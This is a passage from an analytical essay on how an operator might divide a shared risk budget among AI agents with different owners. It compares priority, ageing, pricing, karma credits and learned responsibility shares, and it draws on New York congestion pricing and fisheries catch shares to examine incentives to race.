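High penalties with few audits cost less to run, but they also discourage honest owners from claiming urgency. An owner that isn't sure an auditor would agree that a task is urgent may not risk $40,000, and a truly urgent task will then wait. Zumer and colleagues' model has the same trade-off, where deterring lies can also deter honest claims. Audits should take place after the action, since an agent with ten minutes to stop a payment doesn't have time to assemble evidence.

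An operator that cannot judge urgency could give each owner a fixed number of urgent requests per month. An owner allowed five would have to choose which of its tasks to mark urgent. The label would then distinguish an owner's most urgent tasks from its others, although one owner's fifth most urgent task may be trivial compared with another's sixth.

### Agents at the bottom of the ranking

Under the order A, C, B, D, D never acts if the four agents make the same requests every day. Computer scientists call this starvation. *Operating System Concepts*, a standard textbook by Silberschatz, Galvin and Gagne, repeats a rumour that when MIT shut down one of its computers in 1973, staff found a low-priority job submitted in 1967 that had still not run.

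Fernandez defines a system as free from starvation if every agent with a permissible request is eventually allowed to act. Taking turns achieves this when each action uses one unit of capacity. The system cycles through the agents and skips those that have used up their quotas. But a turn doesn't help D if its action needs the whole daily budget of 100 units and other agents have already used 10. The operator would have to reserve the whole budget for D.

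The usual remedy in computing is ageing, which raises a request's priority the longer it waits. Suppose D's request starts with a score of 2 and gains a point each time the system refuses it, while the other three agents make new requests every day with a score of 7. D's score reaches 7 on the sixth day and 8 on the seventh, when D goes first. It then uses the whole budget, which blocks A, B and C until the next day. If D's next request starts at 2 again, D acts one day in seven.

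Ageing needs a limit, or an old, trivial request will eventually go ahead of a new emergency. The operator can let waiting raise a request to the top of the routine class but no further. Owners will also learn to submit requests early so that the requests age, much as electricity developers joined the grid queue with speculative projects.

A guaranteed minimum works faster. The operator first gives every agent a small amount, then distributes the rest by priority. If the minimum is 10 units each and the priority order is A, C, B, D, then A gets 10 units, B gets 20, C gets 60 and D gets 10. Compared with strict priority, B loses 10 units and D gains them, while C, the higher-ranked of the two large requesters, still gets everything it asked for.

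Hougaard, Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal (2011), in *Baseline Rationing*, study arrangements in which each party has a baseline as well as a claim, as in public health care or the distribution of water in a drought. They show that a rule that satisfies certain principles of impartiality, priority and solidarity still satisfies them when baselines are added. An operator that chose a rule for those properties can therefore add a minimum without losing them.

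A larger minimum gives more weight to equality and less to the ranking. Moulin proposed guaranteeing each party an equal share of the total, or its full claim if that is smaller. The four agents would then be guaranteed 10, 25, 25 and 25 units, leaving 15 to distribute by priority. C, next in line after A, would receive those 15 and end with 40 of the 60 units it needs. If C's task really is urgent and can't be split, giving D 25 units prevents C from completing it, and D can't use them either if its action needs 100.

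## The case for charging a price for headroom

Giving C all 60 units makes sense only if C's task matters more than the tasks it displaces. Under a priority rule, the operator has to either trust the owner's claim that it does or audit it. If headroom has a price, each owner decides whether its agent's action is worth the price, and pays it if so.

### How a cap produces a price

Suppose a unit of headroom is worth $9 to A's owner, $4 to B's, $5 to C's and $2 to D's. At a price of $3 per unit, A, B and C buy the 10, 30 and 60 units they need, which uses all 100 available, and D buys nothing. Any price between $2 and $4 gives the same result. Just above $4, B buys nothing and 30 units go unused. Below $2, D buys too, and demand reaches 200 units.

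This price follows from the cap. Let vᵢ be the value of a unit to agent i. An operator that knew these values and wanted the most valuable use of the budget would choose the grants xᵢ, none larger than the agent's request, that maximise Σ vᵢxᵢ while Σ xᵢ ≤ E. The standard method replaces the cap with a penalty of λ per unit:

Σ vᵢxᵢ − λ(Σ xᵢ − E) = Σ (vᵢ − λ)xᵢ + λE

The right-hand side has a separate term for each agent, so the operator can decide each agent's grant without looking at the others. An agent gets its full request if its unit value is above λ and nothing if its unit value is below λ. The operator sets λ so that the grants add up to 100.

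This λ is the shadow price, the value of one more unit of headroom when the budget is fully used. A 101st unit would go to D and add $2. If the budget were one unit smaller, B would give up that unit, at a cost of $4. The two figures differ because the example has only four agents, and any price between $2 and $4 works.

The resulting division is worth $510 to the owners. Equal awards would be worth $420 and proportional shares $355. If D arrived first and received the whole budget, the division would be worth only $200. If the agents arrived in alphabetical order, it would also be worth $510, but only by luck.

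When actions can't be split, there may be no price at which demand matches the budget. With a budget of 90 units, A and C use 70, and the remaining 20 are too few for B. Those 20 units go unused at prices above $4, and demand exceeds the budget at prices below $4.

### Who receives the money

At $3 per unit, the operator collects $300. It could instead give each owner 25 units and let the owners trade. A needs only 10 units and sells 15. D's owner values its units at $2 each and sells all 25. B buys 5 and C buys 35. The agents end up using 10, 30, 60 and 0 units, as before, but the money goes to different people. The table shows each party's gain in dollars if the units trade at $3, including a version where the operator gives out free units in proportion to requests.

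| Party | Operator sells the units | 25 free units each, then trade | Free units in proportion to requests, then trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's owner | 60 | 135 | 75 |
| B's owner | 30 | 105 | 75 |
| C's owner | 120 | 195 | 210 |
| D's owner | 0 | 75 | 150 |
| Operator | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 510 | 510 | 510 |

A price therefore lets the operator decide which agents may act separately from who should benefit from the limited headroom, whereas the other rules tie the two decisions together. With equal allowances, D's owner receives $75 for standing aside, much as a person in quarantine might be compensated for lost wages. If the operator sells the units, D's owner gets nothing. If allowances are proportional to requests, D's owner receives $150, mainly because D requested so much, and every owner would soon learn to request more.

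There is also a case for giving the owners none of the money. If the harm falls on outsiders, they could reasonably claim the $300 as compensation for the risk. Giving the owners free allowances treats them as already having the right to impose 100 units of risk.

Another approach makes each owner pay what its presence costs the others, which economists call a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment. Without A, its 10 units would go to D and be worth $20 there, so A pays $20. B pays $60 and C pays $120 for the same reason. The payments total $200, which is what D's blocked work was worth. Giving the money to D's owner would cover that loss, but D's owner could then collect $390 by claiming that its units were worth $3.90 each.

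Owners can also manipulate a price that changes from day to day. In *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation*, Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2025) studied methods that update shadow prices after every round according to recent use. If C buys nothing on Monday, the price falls, and C can buy for less on Tuesday. In their simulations of such a method, agents that learned from experience misreported their values, and the resources went to less valuable uses.

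Dai and colleagues propose freezing the prices for a stretch of rounds, so that a false report can't change them immediately. They add payments based on the VCG rule and occasional random rounds, so that agents lose by lying. In their model, agents report almost truthfully in most rounds and the total always stays within the long-run limits. But the model assumes the payments don't go back to the agents, so they can't be used to compensate D.

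### Tolls, queues and networks

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that people should pay for the harm they cause others. In a well-known example, a long road always takes an hour, and a short road takes x hours when a fraction x of all drivers use it. Every driver takes the short road because it is never slower than the long one, so every trip lasts an hour. If half the drivers took each road, the average trip would last 45 minutes. With that split, one more driver on the short road would add half an hour of delay in total for the others on it. A toll on the short road that drivers consider equal to half an hour makes them split evenly.

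Pigou's fee depends on the harm, while the shadow price of a safety budget depends on how scarce the headroom is. If each unit of risk does $3 of expected harm to outsiders, a $3 fee leads to 100 units of risk, the same as the cap. If the harm is $1 per unit, all four agents pay the $1 fee and the total is 200 units. If it is $6, only A's action is worth the fee, and a cap of 100 is too loose because it lets B and C act even though they do more damage than their work is worth.

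The two kinds of price can work together. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (Su, Mehr and Sastry, 2026) models users who slow each other down and face hard capacity limits. Under certain conditions, a fee for the delay each user adds, plus a fee for any capacity that is full, leads self-interested users to the best overall outcome, even if they value destinations differently.

In William Vickrey's bottleneck model, a toll can replace the cost of queueing. Suppose sixty commuters all want to arrive at nine o'clock, nobody may be late, and a bridge lets one car through per minute. Each minute of earliness costs a commuter 10 cents. Someone who crosses at eight meets no queue but arrives an hour early, at a cost of $6. Crossing later means arriving less early, so commuters switch to later times until queueing raises the total cost there to $6 as well. The person who arrives on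 time therefore loses $6 worth of time in the queue.

A toll that rises from zero at eight to $6 at nine removes the queue. Each commuter is as well off as before, because the toll replaces the wait. The city gains about $180 in revenue, whereas the time lost in the queue benefited nobody.

A shared safety budget has no such queue for a price to remove, and selling headroom doesn't create more of it. The gains therefore come from giving headroom to more valuable tasks and from owners spending less to claim it early.

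The mathematician Frank Kelly and his colleagues applied shadow prices to data networks in 1998. In their scheme, each user chooses how much to pay, and the network divides its capacity in proportion to the payments. If agent i offers wᵢ, the price is λ = Σ wᵢ / E and the agent receives xᵢ = wᵢ / λ. When E is 100 units, offers of $30, $90 and $180 from A, B and C produce a price of $3 per unit and grants of 10, 30 and 60 units. The operator doesn't need to know any owner's unit value.

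When every user pays the same amount, the resulting allocation is *proportionally fair*. This means that moving to any other possible allocation would change the users' shares by percentages that add up to zero or less. With a single budget and no grant larger than the request, proportional fairness gives the same allocation as the equal-awards rule.

Equal awards and proportional fairness differ when an action counts against several budgets. Suppose one agent's actions use two budgets of 100 units, while two other agents use one budget each. Equal awards gives all three agents 50 units. Proportional fairness gives the agent that uses both budgets 33.3 units and the others 66.7 each, because every unit of its work uses room in both budgets. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* that the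 internet's standard method of controlling congestion already produces fair shares of this kind without charging anyone.

### New York's toll

Vickrey first proposed congestion pricing in 1952, for New York's subway. Manhattan introduced a toll for drivers on 5 January 2025, after rejected proposals, protests and lawsuits. According to NBER's *Impact of New York City's Congestion Pricing Program*, the toll is $9 for each day a car enters the zone during peak hours. Trucks and buses are charged between $14.40 and $21.60, and the toll adds 75 cents to a taxi trip and $1.50 to a rideshare trip. The original plan was $15 for cars, which Elokda and colleagues call an already conservative estimate of the price that would eliminate congestion. 6sqft's *One year of congestion pricing in NYC, 27 million fewer vehicles* reports that the car toll will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031, and that first-year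 revenue was on track for $550 million.

In the first year, about 73,000 fewer vehicles entered the zone each day, a drop of 11%, according to the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the scheme and receives the money. Morning traffic on the crossings moved 23% faster on average. The change was smaller inside the zone, where vehicles drove 7.1% fewer miles between January and September 2025, according to CiTTi Magazine's report on the MTA's evaluation. Speeds in the zone and on its exempt roads rose 4.6% from the year before.

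*The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) estimates that New York's congestion toll raised speeds in the zone by 11%. It used Google Maps data and compared New York with five other cities, which helps separate the toll's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. More recent evidence is mixed. *Twenty months of the toll* (SparkyData, 2026) reports that entries were still below the first year's level after twenty months, but that the city's yellow-taxi measure of speed had fallen while the state's before-and-after figures had risen.

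Most of the benefit to drivers goes to people who don't pay the toll. Roads outside the zone also sped up, especially those leading into it, and they carry far more trips than the tolled roads. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, Cook and colleagues valued the gain to drivers at $14.3 million a week or more, before counting any use of the revenue. The Public Policy Institute (2025) notes that speeds improved most in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods. This offers some reassurance about who gains, but it doesn't show how heavily the toll falls on poorer people who have to drive into Manhattan.

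Pollution could also have moved to other neighbourhoods. The NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* found that air quality did not worsen near major routes around the zone, although levels of one pollutant beside the Brooklyn-Queens Expressway fell less than expected.

New York set a price and let the amount of traffic adjust. Nobody had promised that entries would fall by 11%, and little would have gone wrong if they had fallen by 8%. The operator of a safety budget has to fix the total instead and let the price adjust.

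### Learning who should feel the penalty

Inside a single system, a price can guide agents without anyone paying it. *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind, Lagrangian Responsibility Allocation (LiRA), for agents that learn by trial and error to maximize reward while sharing a limit on total cost.

Developers usually enforce such a limit by subtracting the same penalty from every agent's reward. LiRA keeps one common penalty level but gives each agent its own share of it. During training, agent i tries to maximise

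rewardᵢ − Σₖ N λₖ ρᵢₖ cₖ

where N is the number of agents, cₖ the group's cost under limit k, λₖ the common multiplier, and ρᵢₖ the agent's share of responsibility. For each limit, the shares add up to one. Suppose there are four agents and one limit, and λ is 3. With equal shares, each agent loses 3 points of reward per unit of shared cost. An agent with a share of one half loses 6 points instead, and the others lose less.

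The multiplier rises when the measured total is above the limit and falls when it is below. The system sets the shares using short trials. It copies the agents partway through training, lets the copies learn a little longer, and measures their total reward. It then adjusts the shares in the direction that raises that reward and discards the copies.

Cao and colleagues prove that under certain conditions each set of shares leads to exactly one equilibrium, a state in which no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. Changing the shares can raise or lower the agents' combined reward, but the group still uses exactly the full budget of every limit that restricts it. The conditions include payoffs with diminishing returns and costs that don't fall off as activity grows. Neural networks don't meet these conditions, so the theorem is only a guide to what to expect from real learning agents.

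In a small example based on one of the paper's games, two agents want to use 60 and 80 units, but the limit is 100, so they must give up 40 between them. Each agent's loss is half the square of what it gives up. If they split the 40 equally, they use 40 and 60 units, and their losses add up to 400. If the first gives up one quarter of the 40 and the second three quarters, each uses 50 units, and their losses add up to 500. Total use is 100 in both cases. If the first agent's losses count three times as much, the unequal split is better, with a weighted loss of 600 instead of 800.

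Cao and colleagues tested LiRA on buildings that share an electricity cap, products that share warehouse capacity, agents that harvest a common resource, and simulated cars. The table compares LiRA with equal shares. Higher welfare is better, even when the figures are negative.

| Task | Agents | Welfare, equal shares | Welfare, LiRA | Limit | Cost, equal shares | Cost, LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
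| CityLearn (buildings) | 3 | −16,870 | −14,510 | 28.76 kWh | 28.44 | 28.73 |
| MABIM (inventory) | 400 | −596.31 million | −591.36 million | 20.35 million | 21.51 million | 21.30 million |
| Harvest | 7 | 42.73 | 50.27 | 68 | 33.24 | 36.82 |
| MetaDrive (cars) | 4 | 49.72 | 64.26 | 1 event per 1,000 steps | 1.017 | 0.890 |

MABIM has a second limit of 32,690, which both methods met. In every task, LiRA had higher average welfare than all the other methods, including one that learns a separate multiplier for each agent. That method did well in MetaDrive, with a welfare of 60.94, but caused 1.337 safety events per thousand steps.

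The figures are weaker evidence on safety. LiRA exceeded one of the two inventory limits, though equal shares exceeded it by more. In CityLearn, the average of 28.73 was just inside the cap, but the three training runs had a standard deviation of 7.48, so at least one must have exceeded it. Cao and colleagues also tried six neighbouring settings of the method on the same three runs. All six exceeded the cap on average, and three produced lower welfare than equal shares. A multiplier that learns from past overruns moves the total toward the limit, whereas a check before each action can refuse any action that would exceed it.

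### Is it fair to burden whoever gives up least?

LiRA tends to give more responsibility to agents that can reduce the shared cost with little sacrifice. In one CityLearn run, buildings 1 and 2 received shares of 0.395 and 0.387, and building 3 received 0.218. The first two had been cooling their rooms too much, so using less electricity raised their comfort scores by 4,430 and 480 points. Building 3 already tended to be too warm, and its score fell by 30. Few people would object to this division, because the buildings with the most responsibility ended up better off.

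D is in a harder position. It gives up $2 per unit, less than any other agent would, but it loses $200 in total, and it loses that every day if the values stay the same. Asking D to stand aside once because C's task is worth more seems reasonable. Asking it every day uses D's owner as a permanent means of enriching the other owners, which conflicts with the separateness of persons that Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey emphasise. The objection is much weaker if the owners who gain compensate D, but LiRA maximises a sum of rewards and doesn't arrange such payments.

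Restricting the most flexible agents may also discourage flexibility. Suppose C's owner spends money to make C's task easy to postpone. A method like LiRA would then restrict C more often, which would benefit competitors that had made no such effort. A company training all its own agents can ignore this problem, but it matters when agents have separate owners, who could also exaggerate how much a restriction harms them.

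Finally, someone has to decide how much each party's losses count. Cao and colleagues weighted every agent's reward equally, which is natural for three buildings measured on the same comfort scale. But a hospital's drug order and a retailer's sale have no common scale. Prices avoid that problem by measuring both in dollars, but the answer then depends on how much money each owner has.

### Moving risk allowances between robots

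EQUIRIS is the method, described earlier, by which Parimi and Williams moved risk allowance to the robots that needed it. Their other method, WALRIS, uses a price. The planner announces a price p for risk, and each robot considers slightly smaller and larger allowances and chooses the route with the lowest value of

length + p × risk.

If the routes together exceed the limit, the planner raises the price, and robots switch to longer, safer routes. Otherwise, the planner saves the plan if it is the shortest so far, then lowers the price to look for shorter routes. Each search takes at most twenty rounds. For our four agents, a search between $0 and $12 would start at $6, where only A buys, and then try $3, where demand is exactly 100 units.

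WALRIS was more reliable than EQUIRIS when the risk limit was tightest, and it also found shorter routes when the limit was looser. Neither method is guaranteed to find the best plan, and either may miss a plan that exists. Parimi and Williams attribute this to EQUIRIS's single attempt at a transfer and to WALRIS's limited search.

The methods also differ in how they treat the robots that give up risk allowance. EQUIRIS goes through the robots with spare allowance in a fixed order and takes all it can from each until it has enough, so a robot early in the list may lose its whole surplus while a later one loses nothing. In WALRIS, every robot faces the same price and gives up allowance only where the detour is short enough. WALRIS would be easier to defend if the robots had different owners, although the owner of a robot that takes a detour still wouldn't be paid for it.

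### The richest owner can buy the headroom

D's units may be worth only $2 each because its task is trivial, or because D works for a free clinic that can't pay more. The price doesn't distinguish these cases, and a wealthy owner could outbid the clinic every day. Americans made a similar complaint about "Lexus lanes", the nickname for express lanes that solo drivers can pay to use. According to Elokda and colleagues, many people in the United States also opposed letting internet providers charge websites different prices for bandwidth.

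Removing the price doesn't necessarily remove the advantage of wealth. Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues (2022), in *CARMA*, point out that when Chinese cities restricted driving by number plate, rich people bought extra cars. An owner with money can likewise buy a faster connection to get ahead in a queue, or run more agents where each one gets an equal share. A price at least raises money that the operator can use to help poorer owners. Equal tradable allowances also help, because the clinic can sell its 25 units, but it then has cash and its patients still go untreated.

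A stronger reply replaces money with *karma*, credits that owners can't buy or sell. In the CARMA design, each commuter starts with the same number of credits and bids them for a place in a fast lane. The highest bidders get in, a random draw settles ties at the threshold, and everyone else uses the slow lane. At the end of the day, the system shares out the credits the winners spent, so someone who stays in the slow lane today can bid more tomorrow.

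Karma relies on repeated bidding. If the operator asks just once which tasks are urgent, everyone claims the highest urgency. Elokda, Censi and colleagues cite Aanund Hylland's 1980 theorem that, without money and with at least three possible outcomes, a rule that is efficient and never rewards lying must in effect pick someone at random and give that person their preferred outcome. When bidding is repeated, a bidder who exaggerates uses up credits they could have spent on a more important day.

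In the CARMA model, access to the fast lane doesn't depend on income, and every group of commuters does better on average than with no policy. In simulations, karma reduced congestion almost as much as the best possible toll. According to the paper, however, bidding is harder to implement and less intuitive than other policies. These results come from a model of commuting, with no trial on a real road.

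Under karma, D's owner could stay out for several days, collect a share of the credits that the others pay, and then win the whole budget on the day it needs it most. That day's work would be worth $200 instead of $510. Whether this is a real loss depends on whether a dollar means as much to one owner as to another, which defenders of karma doubt. Elokda, Censi and colleagues prefer to maximise Nash welfare, the product of what each person gains over the long run. Doubling one person's gain counts as much as doubling anyone else's, so wealth carries no extra weight.

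Credit schemes have different rules on saving. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) studies credits that nobody can save, trade or transfer, so each buyer can only decide how to spread a fixed budget over the items on offer. This would prevent owners from hoarding credits, but it would also prevent D's owner from saving up for one important day. *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (2026) uses credits to exchange air traffic slots that participants already hold. The credits have value only because they help their holders obtain slots later. Four owners with 25 units each could trade in much the same way without money.

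Credits can't meet every goal at once. *Credit Fairness* (2026) reports a result by Freeman and colleagues on shared pools where agents still gain a little from units beyond their main needs. In these pools, no rule that allocates units as it goes along can always be efficient and also prevent agents from gaining by lying. It also can't always be efficient and leave every agent at least as well off as with a fixed share of its own.

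Karma suits commuters better than companies. Each person makes roughly one commute, so equal credits are a natural starting point. Owners differ much more in size, since one may serve ten customers and another ten million. A company could also set up subsidiaries to collect more credits, or secretly pay D's owner to stay out on a day when C needs the budget. Karma also does little for an owner whose tasks are urgent every day, because that owner never has a quiet day to save credits.

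### Can a price hold a hard cap?

A price influences how much risk owners take but doesn't forbid any of it. *Carbon Pricing in Traffic Networks* (Griesbach, Harks and colleagues, 2025) works out when a price is enough to keep total emissions within a limit. In its model, a government sets one price per unit of emissions, and each driver takes the route that minimizes a combination of travel time and money spent.

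If a vehicle's emissions on a route don't depend on traffic, and there is only one cap, a high enough price always keeps total emissions within the cap, provided the cap is achievable. The purchasing agents' budget resembles this favourable case because each type of action has a fixed charge.

Ties can still cause trouble at particular prices. At exactly $2, D's owner doesn't care whether D buys, so total use could be anything from 100 to 200 units. A slightly higher price solves this if the operator knows which price causes the tie.

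The guarantee can fail when the harm from one action depends on how many others take it. Griesbach and colleagues give an example with two roads, where each vehicle's emissions are proportional to the traffic on its road. Total emissions are lowest, at 0.5, when traffic splits evenly, but one road is faster and no price makes drivers split exactly evenly. At a price of 10, 55% still take the faster road and emissions are 0.505. Emissions get closer to 0.5 as the price rises but never reach it, so pricing can meet any cap slightly above 0.5 but not a cap of exactly 0.5.

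In another of the paper's examples, a network of five roads, raising the price increases emissions. At a low price, drivers split between two routes and emissions total 7. A higher price moves them all to a third route that shares a road with each of the others, and emissions rise to 8. If the operator responded to the overrun by raising the price again, emissions would stay at 8.

Griesbach and colleagues also calculate how much a cap must be loosened before some price can keep emissions within it. If each vehicle's emissions are a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to traffic, it is always enough to set the cap a third above any total that drivers could stay below. An extra third might be acceptable for a city's emissions, but few people would accept it for a limit on irreversible harm. The same concern applies to AI agents whose losses rise together, since a sale that one agent could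 easily reverse may be impossible to reverse when fifty try at once.

An operator that doesn't know how much the owners value headroom may raise the price too late. Suppose it posts a price of $3, and then an alert triples the value of headroom to B, C and D, to $12, $15 and $6 a unit. All four agents buy at $3, and the total reaches 200 units before the operator can react.

The best reply is to fix the quantity and let the price adjust. The operator can auction 100 units, or issue 100 tradable ones, and keep the usual check before each action so that no agent can use headroom it doesn't hold. Similarly, the planner in WALRIS accepts a plan only if its total risk is within the limit, whatever the price. In Griesbach and colleagues' model of tradable credits, the market produces the same traffic patterns as a suitable price would, but nobody has to guess that price in advance.

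An auction after the alert would set a price between $6 and $9. A ignored the alert and still values its units at $9, so it would get the 10 units it needs. Under first come, first served, the burst might have blocked it. But A would pay at least twice the earlier price of $3 because of demand it did not help create.

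## Will agents race for headroom?

Racing means spending or reserving headroom earlier than the task needs, for fear that others will take it. An owner that has once paid extra or lost an action because of a burst of demand has a reason to race next time. Racing does harm even when the total stays under the cap, because agents act before they have the best price or information.

For example, two agents, X and Y, work for different owners. Each has a task that will earn its owner $10 if the agent does it tomorrow but only $6 if it acts today. The shared budget covers both days and has room for only one of the tasks. If both agents wait, a lottery tomorrow decides which may act, and each earns $5 on average. If one acts today while the other waits, the early agent earns $6 and the other earns nothing. If both try to act today, the lottery takes place today and each earns $3 on average. The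 table gives X's average earnings first, then Y's.

| | Y waits | Y acts today |
|---|---|---|
| X waits | $5, $5 | $0, $6 |
| X acts today | $6, $0 | $3, $3 |

X earns more by acting today whatever Y does, and the same is true of Y. Both therefore act today and earn $3 each, although they would have earned $5 each by waiting. The race lowers their combined earnings from $10 to $6 without making anyone safer, because the budget allows one task and blocks the other whether they act today or wait.

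The same result holds for any figures where haste loses less than half the task's value. Let v be the value of the task and c the value lost to haste. If Y waits, X gets v − c by acting today and v/2 by waiting, so acting today is better when c < v/2. If Y acts today, X gets (v − c)/2 by acting today and nothing by waiting, so acting today is better when c < v. When c < v/2, both conditions hold, so racing is X's best choice whatever Y does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy.

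At a cost of $6, the owners' expectations start to matter. An agent that acts alone today earns $4, which is less than the $5 it would average if both waited. But if X expects Y to act today, X should act too, because it would average $2 by acting and get nothing by waiting. It is therefore stable for both agents to wait or for both to race, and a rumour of a shortage could start a race.

Now let n agents compete for a budget with room for m of their tasks. If everyone waits, each agent expects vm/n, while a single early agent gets v − c for certain. Early moves by others only make waiting worse. Racing is therefore dominant when

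c < v(1 − m/n).

With ten agents and room for one task, an agent should race even if haste reduces the task's value by almost 90%. If each of the fifty purchasing agents wants to place one typical order and the budget has room for thirty-two, an agent should race only if haste reduces the order's value by less than 36%. With only thirty-three such agents, that threshold falls to 3%, so a slight shortage gives agents little reason to hurry.

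If a ledger's reservations are free and don't expire, an agent loses nothing by reserving headroom early. It can reserve today and still act at the best moment later, so every owner should reserve right away, much as power developers filled the grid queues with speculative projects. Deposits and expiry dates discourage this by raising c.

Owners that compete repeatedly may wait without any new rule. Suppose X and Y face the same choice every week, and each owner races forever after the other has raced once. An owner that races first earns $6 that week and $3 in every later week, while waiting earns each owner $5 every week. If an owner values next week's earnings at a fraction δ of this week's, waiting is better when 5 ≥ 6(1 − δ) + 3δ, or δ ≥ 1/3. Most companies are more patient than that. With ten owners and room for one task, however, waiting earns each of them only $1 a week, and δ has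 to be at least 0.93. This also requires owners to notice who moved early, and a newcomer could upset it. Two or three companies might wait, but owners on a large platform probably would not.

### Which allocation rules remove the incentive

Allocating headroom first come, first served gives agents an incentive to race. A lottery among requests that arrive within the same minute doesn't remove that incentive, because an agent that asks today still enters a draw before one that asks tomorrow. To remove it, the operator has to make timing irrelevant for the whole budget period.

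One way to avoid a race is to draw the lottery at the start and let the winner act at any time. The winner then waits until tomorrow and earns the full $10, so each agent earns $5 on average. Fixed allowances also prevent a race, because no agent can lose its allowance by waiting. Selling headroom to owners in advance has the same effect. Owners may hurry to buy it cheaply, but once they have it, their agents have no reason to act early.

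Proportional and equal shares remove the incentive to race only if the operator collects every request for the period before it grants any. If it recalculates the shares each hour from what is left, early requests still reduce what later ones can get. Under a priority rule, a low-ranked agent can gain by acting before a higher-ranked one appears, unless the operator reserves some headroom.

The operator can also divide a daily budget into hourly ones. An agent then can't use up the afternoon's headroom in the morning, although it may still race within each hour. The drawback is that some headroom goes unused in quiet hours, while busy hours have too little.

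Penalizing the group by shrinking tomorrow's budget, by contrast, makes racing worse. It lowers m while n stays the same, so agents will accept greater downsides from rushing in order to get in first.

### When fishing crews race

Fishing offers good evidence on how people respond to these incentives, because regulators have often capped a fleet's total catch and closed the season once the boats reached the cap. Boats in some areas off Alaska have caught the whole limit for Pacific halibut in under a week, according to Mongabay (2017), an environmental news site. *Slowing the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) describes how racing leads owners to overspend on engines and gear, crews to take more risks at sea, and boats to land so much fish at once that much of it is frozen or canned instead of sold fresh at a higher price. According to the paper, a cap on the whole fleet can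 leave fish for the future, but it "can even make racing worse".

Catch shares give each fisher or group a secure portion of the total catch, which they can take at any time in the season. Earlier evidence that this slows the race had come from selected examples. To test it more broadly, Birkenbach and colleagues matched 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares with 39 similar ones that had not, and compared monthly catches before and after the change. On average, seasons became longer in the fisheries with catch shares. The matching matters because weather or fish prices might have lengthened some seasons anyway.

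Not every fishery followed the average. Some already had rules that spread out the catch, so there was little racing to slow. In a few, the season became significantly shorter. Birkenbach's dissertation, *More Value From the Same Fish* (2018), gives an example from New England, where the cod season lengthened relative to its match while the haddock season shortened. One of the researchers, David Kaczan, suggested in Duke University's *Catch shares slow the 'race to fish'* (2017) that crews may catch minor species quickly to leave time to fish carefully for more valuable ones. An AI agent might likewise finish its minor tasks early for reasons unrelated to its rivals, so early spending alone doesn't prove that agents are racing.

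Catch shares have also helped fleets stay within their limits. EDF's *Sharing the catch means more for everyone* cites a government study which found that fisheries with catch shares exceeded their limits only twice in the period it covered, though EDF is an environmental group that campaigns for such programmes. This benefit matters less for a safety budget, because a check before each action already prevents overruns, at least as measured in the ledger.

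Dividing the catch has caused more dispute. Regulators usually base shares on past catches, which favours established boats. Mongabay reports that halibut shares in parts of Alaska sold for about $60 a pound, a serious obstacle for young people in coastal towns. In New England, the number of boats fishing for cod, haddock and similar species fell from 601 to 450 after catch shares began, and a fifth of the operations took roughly 85% of the earnings. Alaska restricts who may buy shares, bans leasing and limits how much one person can own. An operator that ended a race by basing allowances on past use could prompt similar complaints, and would also reward the agents that had raced hardest.

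### Racing in the laboratory

A laboratory experiment can separate the effect of a quota rule from other changes in a fishery, which is harder to do in the field. In *An experimental examination of fisheries with concurrent common pool and individual quota management* (Anderson and Uchida, 2014), participants ran simulated boats, some under a common quota and some under individual quotas. Those with a common quota raced and sold their fish at low prices. Those with individual quotas in the same fishery waited until the common season closed, then sold at higher prices over the rest of the year. After trying both systems, participants chose individual quotas by three to one.

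*Distributional Effects of Catch-Quota Management Regimes in a Heterogeneous and Uncertain Environment* (Li, Zhang and Yi, 2025) extended the experiment with 144 participants in groups of twelve. In the basic version, each person could fish up to seven days a week for 52 weeks. A day at sea cost 500 in the experiment's currency and brought in 30 fish. The total quota was 3,000 fish per person, or 100 days of fishing each. The price started at 50 and fell by 0.012 for every fish the group sold that week.

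In theory, selfish players with a common quota fish every day until the season closes in week 15, and each earns 10,576 for the year. With individual quotas, they fish about two days a week all year and each earns 75,077. They catch the same number of fish either way, so the race cuts profit by 86% only because it floods the market. The participants' behaviour went in the predicted direction, with short seasons under the common quota and evenly spread fishing under individual quotas.

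In another version, three people in each group could catch 60 fish a day and the other nine only 20. In theory, a fast fisher earns 133,560 under the common quota and 100,077 with an individual one, while a slow fisher earns 1,480 and 50,077. In the experiment, the fast fishers also earned more on average under the common quota, and they chose individual quotas less often. The owners of the fastest AI agents may have a similar interest in continuing a race that makes the whole group poorer. An operator that lets all owners vote on the allocation rule should expect some resistance from those with the fastest agents.

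### A limit on accidental harm

A cap on bycatch is more like a shared safety budget than a cap on the catch itself is, because it limits unintended harm. If a cod fleet reaches its halibut bycatch limit, regulators may close the season even though plenty of cod quota remains. The closure also applies to captains who carefully avoided halibut.

Abbott and Wilen (2006), in *Strategic Joint Production Under Common-Pool Output Quotas*, modelled this situation. Each captain chooses how many fish to catch per day, and bycatch rises faster than the catch, because avoiding other species takes time. The season's length is the smallest of three numbers:

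- the fish quota divided by the fleet's daily catch,
- the bycatch quota divided by the fleet's daily bycatch,
- the longest season that the rules allow.

Fishing faster wastes a bycatch quota when bycatch rises faster than the catch. Suppose a fleet lands 10 tons of fish and catches 1 ton of bycatch a day, and daily bycatch rises with the square of the daily catch. A bycatch quota of 10 tons then lasts ten days, and the fleet lands 100 tons. At half the speed, daily bycatch falls to a quarter of a ton, so the quota lasts forty days and the fleet lands 200 tons with the same total bycatch.

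No single captain has enough reason to slow down. In a fleet of twelve equal boats, a captain who catches 12% more each day raises the fleet's daily catch by only 1%. If the season ends when the fleet reaches its fish quota, it becomes about 1% shorter. The captain keeps the extra fish, while the other eleven boats bear most of the loss from the shorter season.

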